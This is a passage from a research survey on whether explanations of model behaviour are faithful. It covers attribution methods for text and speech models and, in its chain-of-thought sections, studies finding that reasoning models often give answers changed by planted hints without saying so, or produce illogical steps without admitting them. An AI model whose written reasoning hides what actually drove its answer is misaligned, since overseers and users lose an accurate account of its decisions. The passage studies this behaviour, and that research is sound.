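| e-SNLI | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

Attention matched human annotations best on five of the seven datasets, but it had the worst comprehensiveness of the three methods on all seven. On e-SNLI, the words with the highest attention weights supported the model's answer less well than words chosen at random.

LIME scored highest on comprehensiveness, followed by gradients and then attention, on six of the seven datasets. This ranking was more consistent than the one image researchers found across classifiers, although it covers only three methods and fairly similar networks. The comparison also favours LIME because both LIME and the comprehensiveness test work by deleting words.

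Another approach selects a rationale before making a prediction. In a design by Tao Lei and colleagues (2016), one network selects words and a second network predicts from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard the rationale as faithful by construction, since the second network has no other input. Their version, trained without human rationales, scored 0.92 out of 1 on film reviews, compared with 0.97 for a model given the whole review. The words it selected overlapped little with the human rationales, scoring 0.32 out of 1.

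The guarantee covers what text the second network received, but not why the first network selected it. DeYoung and colleagues add that it assumes the two networks are independent, but Lei and colleagues trained them together. In principle, the first network could classify the whole review and then select a comma for "negative" and a full stop for "positive". The second network would learn this code and predict well, but a reader would learn nothing from the rationale. In 2020, Sarthak Jain and colleagues proposed a variant that trains the second network separately, which makes it much harder for such a code to develop.

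### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights seemed to explain a model's prediction without a separate explanation method. The simpler attention networks of the 2010s turned each word into a vector, gave each vector a weight, and based their output on the weighted average. The weights added up to 1, so researchers could draw them as a heatmap over the sentence. In *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) reviewed 50 papers and found that 29 explained outputs by scoring features. They suggest that attention was a popular way to do this because people can easily interpret words.

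*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested two predictions that follow if attention weights faithfully explain a model's output. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different output.

Attention agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. On IMDB film reviews, its average rank correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. On a task of telling baseball messages from hockey messages, both figures were around 0.1. Gradients and deletion are not ground truth either, but they agreed with each other noticeably better than attention agreed with either.

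In one negative review from the second test, the network put most of its attention on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of attention weights that emphasised "was" and left the output at 0.01, which is strongly negative. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006.

The likely cause is that the network mixes information from different words before it applies attention. Jain and Wallace mainly tested recurrent networks that read the text in both directions, so the vector at the position of "was" also carries information about "waste" and the rest of the review. The attention weight at a position therefore applies to more than the word there. When they used a network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.65.

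Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what one means by explanation, and that a test must take the whole model into account. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights and held everything else fixed, and a network trained in the normal way might never produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests:

- Give every word the same weight. If the model performs as well as before, attention was not doing much on that task and there is little to explain.
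- Train the model from several random starting points, to learn how much the weights vary by chance.
- Freeze the weights from a trained model and use them in a diagnostic model, to see whether they contain useful information.
- Train a complete model to produce misleading weights, instead of altering the weights afterwards.

"Attention is not not Explanation" found reliable alternative attention weights in some cases, but those weights did poorly on a diagnostic that kept them frozen. The learned weights therefore carried information that the alternatives lacked, and the earlier experiments had not shown that attention is useless as an explanation.

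Both sets of findings can be true. Different attention heatmaps can be compatible with the same output, so a heatmap may not show which words were responsible for it, but it can still carry information about the task. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises extreme care with attention patterns, while using them to diagnose a model that focuses on the wrong part of the data.

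No experiment ended the dispute, and *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged that it was unlikely to be resolved soon. By then, the models under study had changed. Jain and Wallace studied networks with one set of attention weights per output, whereas the smaller standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 sets each, or 144 in total. Every layer after the first also applies its weights to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. To explain an output of such a model by its attention weights, researchers must first choose or combine some of the 144 sets, and they need to test that choice separately.

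### Planted shortcuts and retraining

ERASER and the attention experiments had no record of which words the model used. Jumelet and Zuidema recount that Bastings and colleagues supplied one in 2022 by adding a shortcut to the training data that a model could exploit. The source tag in the horse photographs was also such a shortcut, though an accidental one.

For such a test, a researcher might take a set of film reviews, insert a meaningless word into only the positive ones, and train a classifier on the set. The researcher then inserts the word into negative reviews. If the classifier's label changes to "positive", the classifier relies on the word, and a faithful attribution method should rank the word at or near the top in importance.

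Jumelet and Zuidema call this a grey-box test because researchers know one thing the model relies on but not what else it uses. One conspicuous word is also easier to find than evidence spread across a paragraph. Failing the test therefore counts seriously against a method, but a method that passes may still explain ordinary reviews poorly.

Andreas Madsen and colleagues adapted the retraining test from images to text by masking the highest-scoring words instead of replacing pixels. Text can repeat the same evidence in different words, so a model retrained with "dreadful" masked can still learn from "a waste of time". The team therefore recalculated the scores after each round of masking and then masked again, which gradually uncovers the repeated evidence. As with images, however, the test still examines retrained models rather than the original.

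### Attribution when the model writes text

A text or photograph classifier makes one prediction per input, whereas a chatbot makes a new prediction for every token it writes, based on the prompt and everything written so far. For a prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 100, attribution yields 50,000 scores for the influence of prompt tokens on answer tokens, and another 4,950 for the influence of earlier answer tokens on later ones.

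Adding up the scores can hide which parts of the prompt an answer depended on. In a worked arithmetic problem, the final number may depend almost entirely on the line above it, which depended on a figure in the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) introduces CAGE, a method that traces influence through these intermediate steps. In all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, CAGE beat a simpler method that does not trace them, by an average of 11%, and 16% on mathematics problems. The comparisons included the deletion test developed for images, so their results also depend on how the researcher removes part of the input.

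Removing text also works less well as a test when the model learned the answer in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapted comprehensiveness and sufficiency to the sentences a model writes. The researchers removed the source sentences identified as important, had the model write again and checked whether the new text still supported the original sentence. The removal had a limited effect for every attribution method, because a model can write plausible text from what it learned in training. Image classifiers can fall back on other parts of a photograph, but a researcher can remove those from the input too.

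Some tests for text remove part of each token's vector instead of the whole token, and keep more of the vector for tokens with higher scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that this can make comparisons between methods unfair. If one method scores three tokens 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another scores them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the rankings are identical, but the test keeps about 80% of the information for the first method and 20% for the second. The paper proposes rescaling the scores so that the test keeps the same expected amount of information for every method.

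Explanation methods may also miss information that a text omits. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared pairs of sentences that differed by one emotional cue, and scored internal features from a sparse autoencoder instead of words. Attribution located inserted cues fairly well, scoring 0.792 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but it scored 0.520 for deleted cues.

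*Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes removal tests such as ERASER's from a check that the scores add up to the change in the output. Integrated Gradients always passes that check, regardless of how removing the top-scoring words affects the output.

### Explanations that the model writes

A chain of thought is much easier to read than thousands of scores. Unlike a heatmap, it comes from the same process that produces the answer, and later tokens can depend on it. It might therefore be part of the computation, or it might be an explanation made to fit an answer that was already fixed.

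The most common test adds a cue to a question. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives an example. A model correctly answers that the Mississippian culture built temple mounds. The researchers then add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam, and the model changes its answer to Hohokam. A second model reads the chain of thought and decides whether it describes the professor's influence. Some responses do, while others just assert that the Hohokam built the mounds.

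Chua and Evans compared reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, with ordinary models. The table shows how often the chain of thought described the cue in cases where the cue had changed the answer.

| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
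| Long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| Black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| Answer inserted earlier in the conversation | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

When the user instead asked "Are you sure?", almost no response from any model attributed the change of answer to the question.

Answers changed 1% to 5% of the time for reasons unrelated to the cue, while the cues changed them about 10% to 30% of the time. A few of the answers counted as influenced must therefore have changed by accident, with no influence to describe. But only switches to the suggested option count, so accidents cannot explain why as few as 0% to 13% of explanations described the cue's influence.

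Chua and Evans suspect that training causes part of the difference. Developers often train ordinary models to produce responses that score well with a reward model, which approximates human preferences and scores both the reasoning and the answer. But DeepSeek-R1 learned mainly from whether its final answers were correct. When the researchers used GPT-4o as a reward model, it preferred responses that did not mention the cue. This evidence is indirect because they did not have the developers' reward models.

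### How often the cue goes unmentioned

Later measurements differ widely. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. A written hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

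How often chains of thought acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. The rate was 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and 79.4% for an answer key obtained without authorisation. Model size was a very weak predictor of the rate.

Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier 39%. His hints were more explicit, which may make them easier to mention, and the provider may have updated the model. The rate also depends on the method of judging. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for telltale phrases gave 74.4%, the same search with a panel of three language models for unclear cases gave 82.6%, and judging by Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%.

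| Model or hint | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% (1st of 12) | 68.3% (7th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Professor's opinion, all models | 97.3% | 53.9% |

The phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor. For this hint, 883 cases passed the phrase search but failed Claude Sonnet 4's check, and only two did the reverse. Young had no human labels to show which method was closer to the truth, so the two rates are best read as measures of different things.

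The result also depends on which text the reader sees. Reasoning models write a long draft, then a separate answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both texts for keywords that mention the hint in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. The hint appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the draft in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%. A user who sees only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements. A keyword match is weak evidence of a useful acknowledgement, so the share of useful ones is probably smaller in both texts.

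### Whether an omitted cue makes the reasoning unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. A model's computation involves many influences at once, and a short text has to leave some out. They repeated the cue test on three small models, and it labelled at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same chains.

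One test replaced a model's entire chain of thought with three dots to see whether its answer depended on that text. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, with rates of up to 60%. Another test made a model unlearn individual reasoning steps and checked whether its answer changed. For one model, at least half of the chains of thought that could be tested this way contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

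Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the cue. For one model, with the professor's opinion as the cue, this chance rose to almost 90% with 16 responses. They take the rise as a sign that responses omitted the cue for lack of space. But this measure can be high even when few responses mention the cue. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A user normally reads one response, which would omit the cue 87% of the time.

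Their strongest evidence comes from separating a cue's direct effect on an answer from its indirect effect, in which the cue changes the chain of thought and that changes the answer. Suppose that with no cue and its original reasoning, the model gives the answer the cue suggests a probability of 0.10. Adding the cue but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 0.40, so the direct effect is 0.30. Leaving the cue out but using the reasoning the model wrote with the cue present gives 0.50, so the indirect effect is 0.40.

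When the cue was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models, even though their chains of thought did not mention the professor. The direct effect generally dominated when the cue was a tag containing the answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) likewise defines reasoning as faithful if the prompt influences the answer only through it. A chain of thought could meet this definition without mentioning the professor, but it would still mislead a reader who wanted to know what would have changed the answer. Someone who reads an argument that the Hohokam built temple mounds will look for errors about the Hohokam, and will not think of deleting the professor's opinion from the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava are right that the text may help produce the answer, but it can do so without accurately reporting the reasons for that answer.

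The researchers acknowledge that the language model they used to judge whether a response mentioned the cue was poor at finding mentions, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. When they repeated the tests with dots and unlearning on responses that contained none of the cue's words, the conclusions held.

Cue tests also use questions that a model can often answer without writing out any reasoning first. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, and that models often keep writing long after the answer is fixed. Rates from multiple-choice questions may therefore understate how faithful reasoning is on hard problems, where the model needs the intermediate steps.

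Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without an artificial cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for written solutions that contain a plainly illogical step without admitting it. People confirmed such steps in 13 of 69 questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 5 of 114 when it used its longer thinking mode, and in 2 of 172 for DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet its own solutions in a separate conversation, it labelled a step as illogical in all 13. It also did so for 40 of the other 56 questions, so the result for the 13 is only limited evidence that it can spot real errors.

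## Explanation of speech models and the tests of it

Explaining a speech recogniser involves the difficulties of both image and text models. Its input is a long series of continuous measurements, like an image, and it outputs text one token at a time, like a chatbot. Other speech models output a single label, such as the speaker's name or "synthetic voice". To explain either kind, researchers have to decide what to mask, what to replace it with and what counts as a changed output.

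### The waveform and the spectrogram give different explanations

Masking 20 milliseconds of a waveform silences every frequency at that moment, whereas masking a patch of a spectrogram can remove the high frequencies and leave the low ones. *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) uses the words "so" and "no" to check whether an explanation picks up differences in frequency. The hiss of the "s" typically has its energy above 4,000 hertz, while the "n" is a murmur at around 250 to 300 hertz. A waveform explanation can show only when the decisive sound occurred, so identifying that sound as the hiss requires a spectrogram explanation.

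The speech model wav2vec2 takes a waveform as input. Shen and colleagues added a step before it that converts a spectrogram into a waveform, so they could score the importance of spectrogram cells as well as waveform samples. They also scored the vectors that the model's first layers compute every 20 milliseconds. Each spectrogram cell affects hundreds of waveform samples, so its gradient is a weighted sum of their gradients, in which positive and negative values can cancel out. A moment that ranks high on the waveform may therefore rank low on the spectrogram, even with the same model and recording.

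Evidence in speech is also redundant, because almost any part of a sentence can reveal who is speaking. Suppose a model outputs 1 if it detects a certain speaker in either half of a recording, and 0 otherwise. If the speaker is heard in both halves, masking either one alone leaves the output at 1. A method that masks one half at a time therefore gives both a score of zero, even though masking them together reduces the output to 0. Written reviews can repeat their evidence too, but speech repeats it even within a single vowel, so masking 10 milliseconds of the vowel leaves similar evidence in the rest.

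### Silence as a signal

Silence is the usual baseline for speech, but in some datasets it is the best predictor of the correct label. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) examined ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection for training detectors of synthetic voices. The genuine recordings had longer silences at the start and end than many of the fake ones, probably because developers usually trim silence from the training data for speech generators.

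Müller and colleagues trained a small network to detect fake speech using only the length of each recording's opening silence. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where a detector misses fakes as often as it rejects genuine recordings, was 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. A larger detector trained on the full recordings had an error rate of 7.4%, which rose to 35.3% when the researchers trimmed the silence from the test recordings. Unfamiliarity with trimmed recordings probably doesn't fully explain the rise, because three detectors trained and tested on trimmed recordings still had error rates of 26% to 27%, compared with 6% to 8% for the same designs with silence. The researchers compare the problem to the source tag in the horse photographs.

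*The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) reports that the proportion of silence matters most for detecting speech generated from text. For detecting voice conversion, which makes a recording of one person sound like another, the content of the silence matters more.

An explanation method that uses silence as its baseline is likely to miss this clue. Integrated Gradients would give a quiet stretch almost no score, just as it gives none to a black horse when the baseline is black. LIME would replace silence with silence, which would barely change the detector's output. The heatmap would leave the pause blank even if the detector depended on it. Researchers have to cut out the silence to find the effect, as Müller and colleagues did.

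Digital silence is not neutral either, because masking methods usually write exact zeros, while recorded silence contains faint background and microphone noise. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (Elabid and Arar, 2026) shows that zeros can also change how WavLM, a widely used speech model, represents the rest of the recording. The model's first layer rescales its values using their average and spread over the whole recording.

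For example, the values 2 and 4 have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so rescaling turns them into −1 and 1. Adding two zeros lowers the average to 1.5 and raises the standard deviation to about 1.66, so rescaling now turns the same 2 and 4 into about 0.3 and 1.5.

Elabid and Arar measured this by padding 500 recordings with zeros to a fixed length. The features in the model's fourth layer differed from the originals by 31% on average, and by 44% if the recordings had been trimmed first. Setting the model to ignore the padding reduced the difference but did not remove it. They did not test masking in the middle of a recording, but zeros there would enter the same average. Part of the effect that a masking method attributes to one word could therefore come from altered features elsewhere.

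### Masking stretches of time

Researchers need a rule for deciding when a transcript has changed before they can explain it. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*, tried two rules on 100 recordings and three speech recognisers. The strict rule used the word error rate, which counts inserted, deleted and substituted words, and treated any difference as a change. The lenient rule used a language model to compare meanings, so "I like apple" and "I'd like an apple" could count as the same.

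The researchers split each recording into frames of 512 samples, or 32 milliseconds, and silenced random selections of frames. Three explanation methods adapted from work on images, including LIME, then ranked the frames by importance to the transcript. The explanation was the smallest set of top-ranked frames that still produced an acceptable transcript when all the others were silenced.

The rule for what counts as a changed transcript had a large effect on the explanations. Under the strict rule, one method's explanations contained 92% of the recording on average, so a user learns almost nothing from them. In these explanations, 98% of the frames stayed the same from one recogniser to another, but two random selections that each cover 92% of a recording would already share about 92% of their frames. The researchers preferred a method from software testing under the lenient rule. Its explanations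 were 74% consistent, a larger improvement over chance, but still covered 56% of the recording.

None of this shows whether the selected frames are the right ones. In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) tested this on the simpler task of recognising phonemes, the individual sounds that distinguish words. They used the same sentence from each of the 630 speakers in TIMIT, a collection in which linguists have marked where each phoneme starts and ends. For every phoneme in the output, they checked whether the explanation ranked the marked segment first.

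They compared three versions of LIME:

- Basic LIME silences random segments anywhere in the sentence, using the linguists' boundaries.
- LIME-WS uses the same segments but silences only those inside a short window that slides along the recording.
- LIME-TS also uses a window, but cuts the recording into equal slices of 70 milliseconds.

| Correct segment ranked | Basic LIME | LIME-WS | LIME-TS |
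|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 49% | 86% |
| In the top three | 62% | 76% | 96% |
| In the top five | 67% | 83% | 97% |

All three versions did better than random rankings, which put the correct segment first at most 3% of the time. The window probably helps because a phoneme depends mainly on nearby sound, so masking distant segments mostly adds noise.

Part of the much larger gain from LIME-TS may come from the scoring rule. With the linguists' boundaries, each phoneme has one correct segment. Equal slices ignore those boundaries, and nearly 40% of the phonemes overlapped more than one slice. Wu and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if it ranked any of the overlapping slices first, and they acknowledge that this made high scores easier to get.

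If a phoneme lasts from 100 to 178 milliseconds, the slices from 70 to 140 and from 140 to 210 both count as correct, although each also contains part of a neighbouring sound. An explanation that wrongly pointed to the next phoneme could therefore highlight the later slice and count as correct. With the linguists' boundaries, the same mistake would count as an error.

The published figures limit how large this effect could be. If LIME-TS had been right for all of the 40% of phonemes reported to overlap several slices, it would still have needed to be right for about 77% of the others to reach 86% overall, well above the 49% for LIME-WS. But the 40% looks low, because any phoneme longer than 70 milliseconds must overlap at least two slices, and the average segment lasted 78 milliseconds. If the true share were 70%, LIME-TS would need to be right for only about 53% of the remaining phonemes,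 and most of its advantage could come from the rule. Scoring both versions by how much of the top-ranked slice lies inside the phoneme would settle the question.

The test also shares a weakness with tests that use object boxes on photographs. It checks whether the explanation points to where the phoneme is, but the recogniser may have identified the phoneme from the sounds around it.

### Whether separately trained copies agree

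Shen and colleagues tested reliability by fine-tuning one pretrained wav2vec2 model. For each task, they fine-tuned it nine times from different random seeds, which gave 36 pairs of copies to compare. The tasks were identifying the speaker, identifying the speaker's gender, and recognising the intent of a spoken command. Intent consisted of an action, an object and a location, such as turning on the lights in the kitchen.

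They explained every copy with gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and feature ablation, which removes one part of the input at a time. Each method scored the waveform, the spectrogram and the vectors from the model's first layers, with silence as the baseline where a method needed one. For masking, they divided the waveform into 10-millisecond pieces, the finest division their computing resources allowed.

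For each recording, they took the top 20% of scores from two copies and measured the overlap:

agreement = (number of positions in both top fifths) / (number of positions in one top fifth)

They averaged this agreement over all recordings. Suppose a recording has ten positions, so the top fifth contains two. If one copy's highest scores are at positions 3 and 4 and another's are at 4 and 7, the two copies share one of two positions, so the agreement is 0.5.

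If two explanations each pick two of ten positions at random, their average agreement is 0.2, because each position in one has a 2 in 10 chance of also being in the other. Chance agreement can be higher for short inputs. The top fifth of a three-word command is less than one word, so it has to be rounded up to one, and two random choices of one word agree a third of the time. Shen and colleagues therefore measured chance agreement by shuffling the scores.

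Agreement was mostly poor. With fine-grained scores, it stayed below 0.6 for nearly every combination of task, method and input form. Integrated Gradients was generally the most reliable method, but it did not exceed 0.5 on most tasks. Its best result was about 0.7, for gender with the model's internal vectors, and this varied widely between pairs. LIME was barely above chance in most cases. The method generally mattered more than the input form.

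Combining the fine-grained scores into one score per word did not help. On the intent tasks, agreement stayed at or below 0.6, although a few words in each command decide the answer. When the researchers masked whole words instead, agreement on those tasks was much higher, and the form of the input mattered less. Agreement improved less for location than for action and object, perhaps because some commands contain several clues to the location.

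Masking a whole word differs from adding up the scores of its pieces because the pieces can be redundant. If a model can recognise "lights" from either half of the word, masking one small piece at a time barely changes the output, so the scores and their average are mostly noise. Masking the whole word removes the evidence in both halves at once.

Masking whole words did not give consistently reliable explanations for gender or speaker identity. Shen and colleagues conclude that standard attribution methods work only when a speech task resembles a text task, where specific words decide the answer. Their results also fit the broader possibility that these methods need evidence in one place and a mask of the right shape to remove it. Words are one example of such evidence. Phonemes may be another, since LIME did well on them with masks of about the right length, although that test measured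 location rather than agreement between copies.

For gender or speaker identity, a more suitable mask might remove a band of frequencies or flatten the pitch throughout the recording. Shen and colleagues scored positions in time, and they list frequency, loudness and pitch as possible targets for later work. Until someone tests such masks, poor results with time segments do not show that standard methods cannot explain these tasks. The experiment also covers only one pretrained model.

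### The assumption behind the agreement score

Shen and colleagues assume that the copies use comparable evidence, and this more basic assumption is open to question. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task, and the copies gave nearly the same answers throughout. They also shared the same first layers, which the researchers had frozen.

But the assumption that the copies use the same clues is doubtful, because speech can contain redundant clues. One copy might recognise a speaker from the vowels and another from the consonants, and both could be right every time. Faithful explanations of the two copies would then disagree, which would lower the method's agreement score. The image network that ignored the objects in the centre likewise used only part of the available evidence. Shen and colleagues themselves suggest that the copies may use redundant clues spread over the utterance for gender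 and speaker identity, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption.

The low scores could therefore come from noisy explanations or from real differences between the copies. The intent results suggest that noise is a large part of the cause. The same copies agreed much better under word masking, so they must have relied on similar words, but their fine-grained explanations had not shown this. No comparable result exists for gender and speaker identity, so the cause of the low agreement on those tasks is still unknown.

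Researchers could separate the two causes by masking the fifth of the input with the highest scores for one copy and giving the result to another copy. If the second copy's output fell as much as the first's, both copies would be relying on similar evidence. Researchers could also run LIME several times on a single copy. Any disagreement between those runs would have to come from LIME's random sampling.

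### Masking a spectrogram and the earlier words

A modern speech recogniser predicts each token from the audio and from the tokens it has already produced. After "twenty", it might output "years" partly because that word often follows. Fucci and colleagues designed SPES to explain both influences in speech recognition and speech translation.

SPES divides the spectrogram into patches with an image-processing tool that groups neighbouring cells of similar energy, so many patches follow natural features of speech, such as the bands of energy in a vowel. It uses three patch sizes, with about 400, 500 and 600 patches per second, up to a maximum number. It then masks a random half of the patches, 20,000 times. Separately, it masks random selections of the earlier tokens 2,000 times by replacing their vectors with zeros.

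Fucci and colleagues fill masked patches with the recording's average energy. They had used the same filler during training, when they hid parts of the spectrogram to make the recogniser more robust. The recogniser had therefore been trained on similar inputs, which is rarely true of models tested with blacked-out photographs or sentences with missing words.

After each masking, SPES compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token with the original ones:

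impact = Σ p(token) × log[p(token) / q(token)]

Here p is the original probability and q is the probability after masking. A patch's score is its average impact over all maskings that included it.

The comparison covers every token because the original token's probability alone can hide differences between patches. Suppose a recogniser originally gives "so" 0.8, "no" 0.1 and "go" 0.1. Masking one patch changes these to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and masking another changes them to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The probability of "so" falls by 0.4 in both cases, but the impacts are 0.39 and 0.33.

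Fucci and colleagues tested the result by deleting the highest-scoring cells in steps of 5% and measuring the word error rate. The error rate should rise quickly, so a high deletion score is good here. The size score measures how much of the input receives high scores, and lower is better. The figures below are for English speech recognition.

| Method | Deletion (high is good) | Size (low is good) |
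|---|---|---|
| Noise with random gaps | 65.0 | 36.9 |
| Masking single cells | 71.4 | 47.9 |
| SPES | 92.5 | 29.7 |
| SPES with a regular grid of patches | 90.7 | 33.3 |
| SPES using only the original token's probability | 87.4 | 29.9 |

A regular grid kept most of the advantage over masking single cells, so grouping the cells mattered more than following the shapes in the spectrogram. This fits Shen and colleagues' finding that small masks work badly on redundant input. The method that adds noise used only 1,000 maskings because it is slow, but SPES also beat it when limited to the same number. The deletion test favours SPES in one respect, because it fills the deleted cells with the same average energy that SPES uses for its masks.

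The explanations also looked plausible. Scores were higher while a word was spoken than at other times, and the scores for "so" and "no" differed at the expected frequencies. For punctuation marks, the end-of-sentence marker, and "years", the scores were scattered across the spectrogram. Fucci and colleagues suggest that the model predicted these tokens mainly from the text. The earlier tokens with the highest scores often made sense, such as the opening bracket for a closing bracket, or "what" for a question mark.

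SPES is less suited to measuring how much the text contributed compared with the audio. It rescales the text scores and the audio scores to the same average and spread before combining them, which removes the difference in their overall size. A high score for an earlier word therefore shows that it stood out from the other words, not that the text mattered more than the audio. A direct test would be to change the audio, keep the earlier words, and see whether the model still writes "years".

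### Attention in current speech recognisers

In *Listening with Attention*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) present LEAF-X, a method that uses a model's attention weights to explain which moments of a recording contributed to each token. It takes far fewer runs of the model than masking the input. They applied it to Whisper and to Canary-Qwen, which connects a speech encoder to a language model.

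LEAF-X gives more influence to sets of attention weights that concentrate on a few moments. In its simplest setting, influence ranges from zero for a set that spreads its weight evenly over the recording to full for a set that puts all its weight on one moment. With four moments, a set that splits its weight equally between two of them gets half the full influence. The method then combines the layers and adjusts the weights by how sensitive the output is to them. It can also switch off attention to the audio in one layer at a time to measure how much that layer matters.

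The researchers compared LEAF-X with seven other methods on both recognisers. On Whisper, LEAF-X had the best deletion score, 0.45, where lower is better. SaCo, an existing method that combines attention with gradients, scored 0.51, Integrated Gradients 0.65 and LIME 0.72. The estimated variation between runs was 0.03 to 0.07, so LEAF-X's lead over LIME is clear but its lead over SaCo is uncertain. SaCo was slightly better at locating when the word was spoken, scoring 0.73 to LEAF-X's 0.72.

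All eight methods ranked in the same order on the deletion test for Canary-Qwen as for the other speech model, even though Canary-Qwen has a different design and was tested on different recordings. Rankings of attribution methods agreed far less between image models. But the speech result comes from only two models, and a single team ran both comparisons.

The preference for concentrated attention suits words, which occupy a short stretch of time, but it would understate evidence spread across a recording, such as an accent that affects how the model interprets every vowel. Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours compact explanations and therefore do not rely on the compactness score alone. They also describe their tests as indirect, and they did not run a user study.

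### Explaining detectors of synthetic voices

Detectors of synthetic voices give a single answer for a whole recording, and a heatmap explaining that answer is hard to read. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (Taylor, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) converts a Grad-CAM heatmap into scores for phonemes and pauses. Whisper transcribes the recording, another program finds where each phoneme begins and ends, and the researchers average the heatmap's values within those boundaries. They applied this method to more than 680,000 recordings from a newer ASVspoof collection with 16 kinds of synthetic voice.

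The important phonemes differed between kinds of synthetic voice and between speakers. The largest difference was for the vowel in "so", where the kind of voice accounted for 13.5% of the variation in the scores. Between 7% and 25% of the attribution fell on pauses and other stretches without speech. This agrees with the earlier evidence that silence matters, but the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how much of the recordings these stretches took up. If they took up 25%, scores spread evenly over time would also place 25% of the attribution on them.

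The phoneme labels may also be less exact than they look. The detector applies Grad-CAM to features from WavLM, and the features at each position already contain information from the rest of the recording. A high score at a vowel may therefore reflect evidence from elsewhere, just as the attention weight on "was" in a film review could reflect the word "waste". Taylor and colleagues also report that evidence for a genuine voice peaked about 10 to 15 milliseconds from a phoneme boundary, which is less than the 20 milliseconds between WavLM's vectors.

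Taylor and colleagues caution that Grad-CAM does not establish causes, and they plan to test their explanations by removing phonemes. That test is important because detectors can depend on something other than speech. When Elabid and Arar trimmed only the test recordings from the 2019 collection, error rates rose by 6 to 20 percentage points for classifiers built on features from each of WavLM's 12 layers. An explanation that listed only suspicious vowels would not have revealed this dependence.

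*XSQ-AST* (2026) looks for faults in synthetic speech with a model that rates speech quality. The model outputs a score rather than a class, so Grad-CAM needs a substitute for the class. The method uses a perfect score as that substitute and marks the spectrogram patches that lower the score most. This assumes that the model starts from a perfect score and subtracts for each fault, but a different model might combine the evidence in another way.

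A sentence may be more useful than a heatmap to someone deciding whether a recording is fake. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) describes a hypothetical detector that could name the program that made the recording and the person whose voice was used. Researchers can check those names against the facts, which they cannot do with a heatmap. But they usually treat identifying the program and the person as separate classification tasks, and a system could identify the program correctly even if the detector had judged the recording by its opening silence.

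### Explanations that people can hear

*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) introduced L-MAC, a method that isolates the part of a recording that supports the classifier's answer so that people can listen to it.

Many audio classifiers use a compressed spectrogram that merges neighbouring frequencies and cannot be turned back into the original sound. L-MAC therefore applies its mask to a full spectrogram of the recording. It then converts the result into sound using the timing of the original recording's sound waves, which a spectrogram of energy leaves out.

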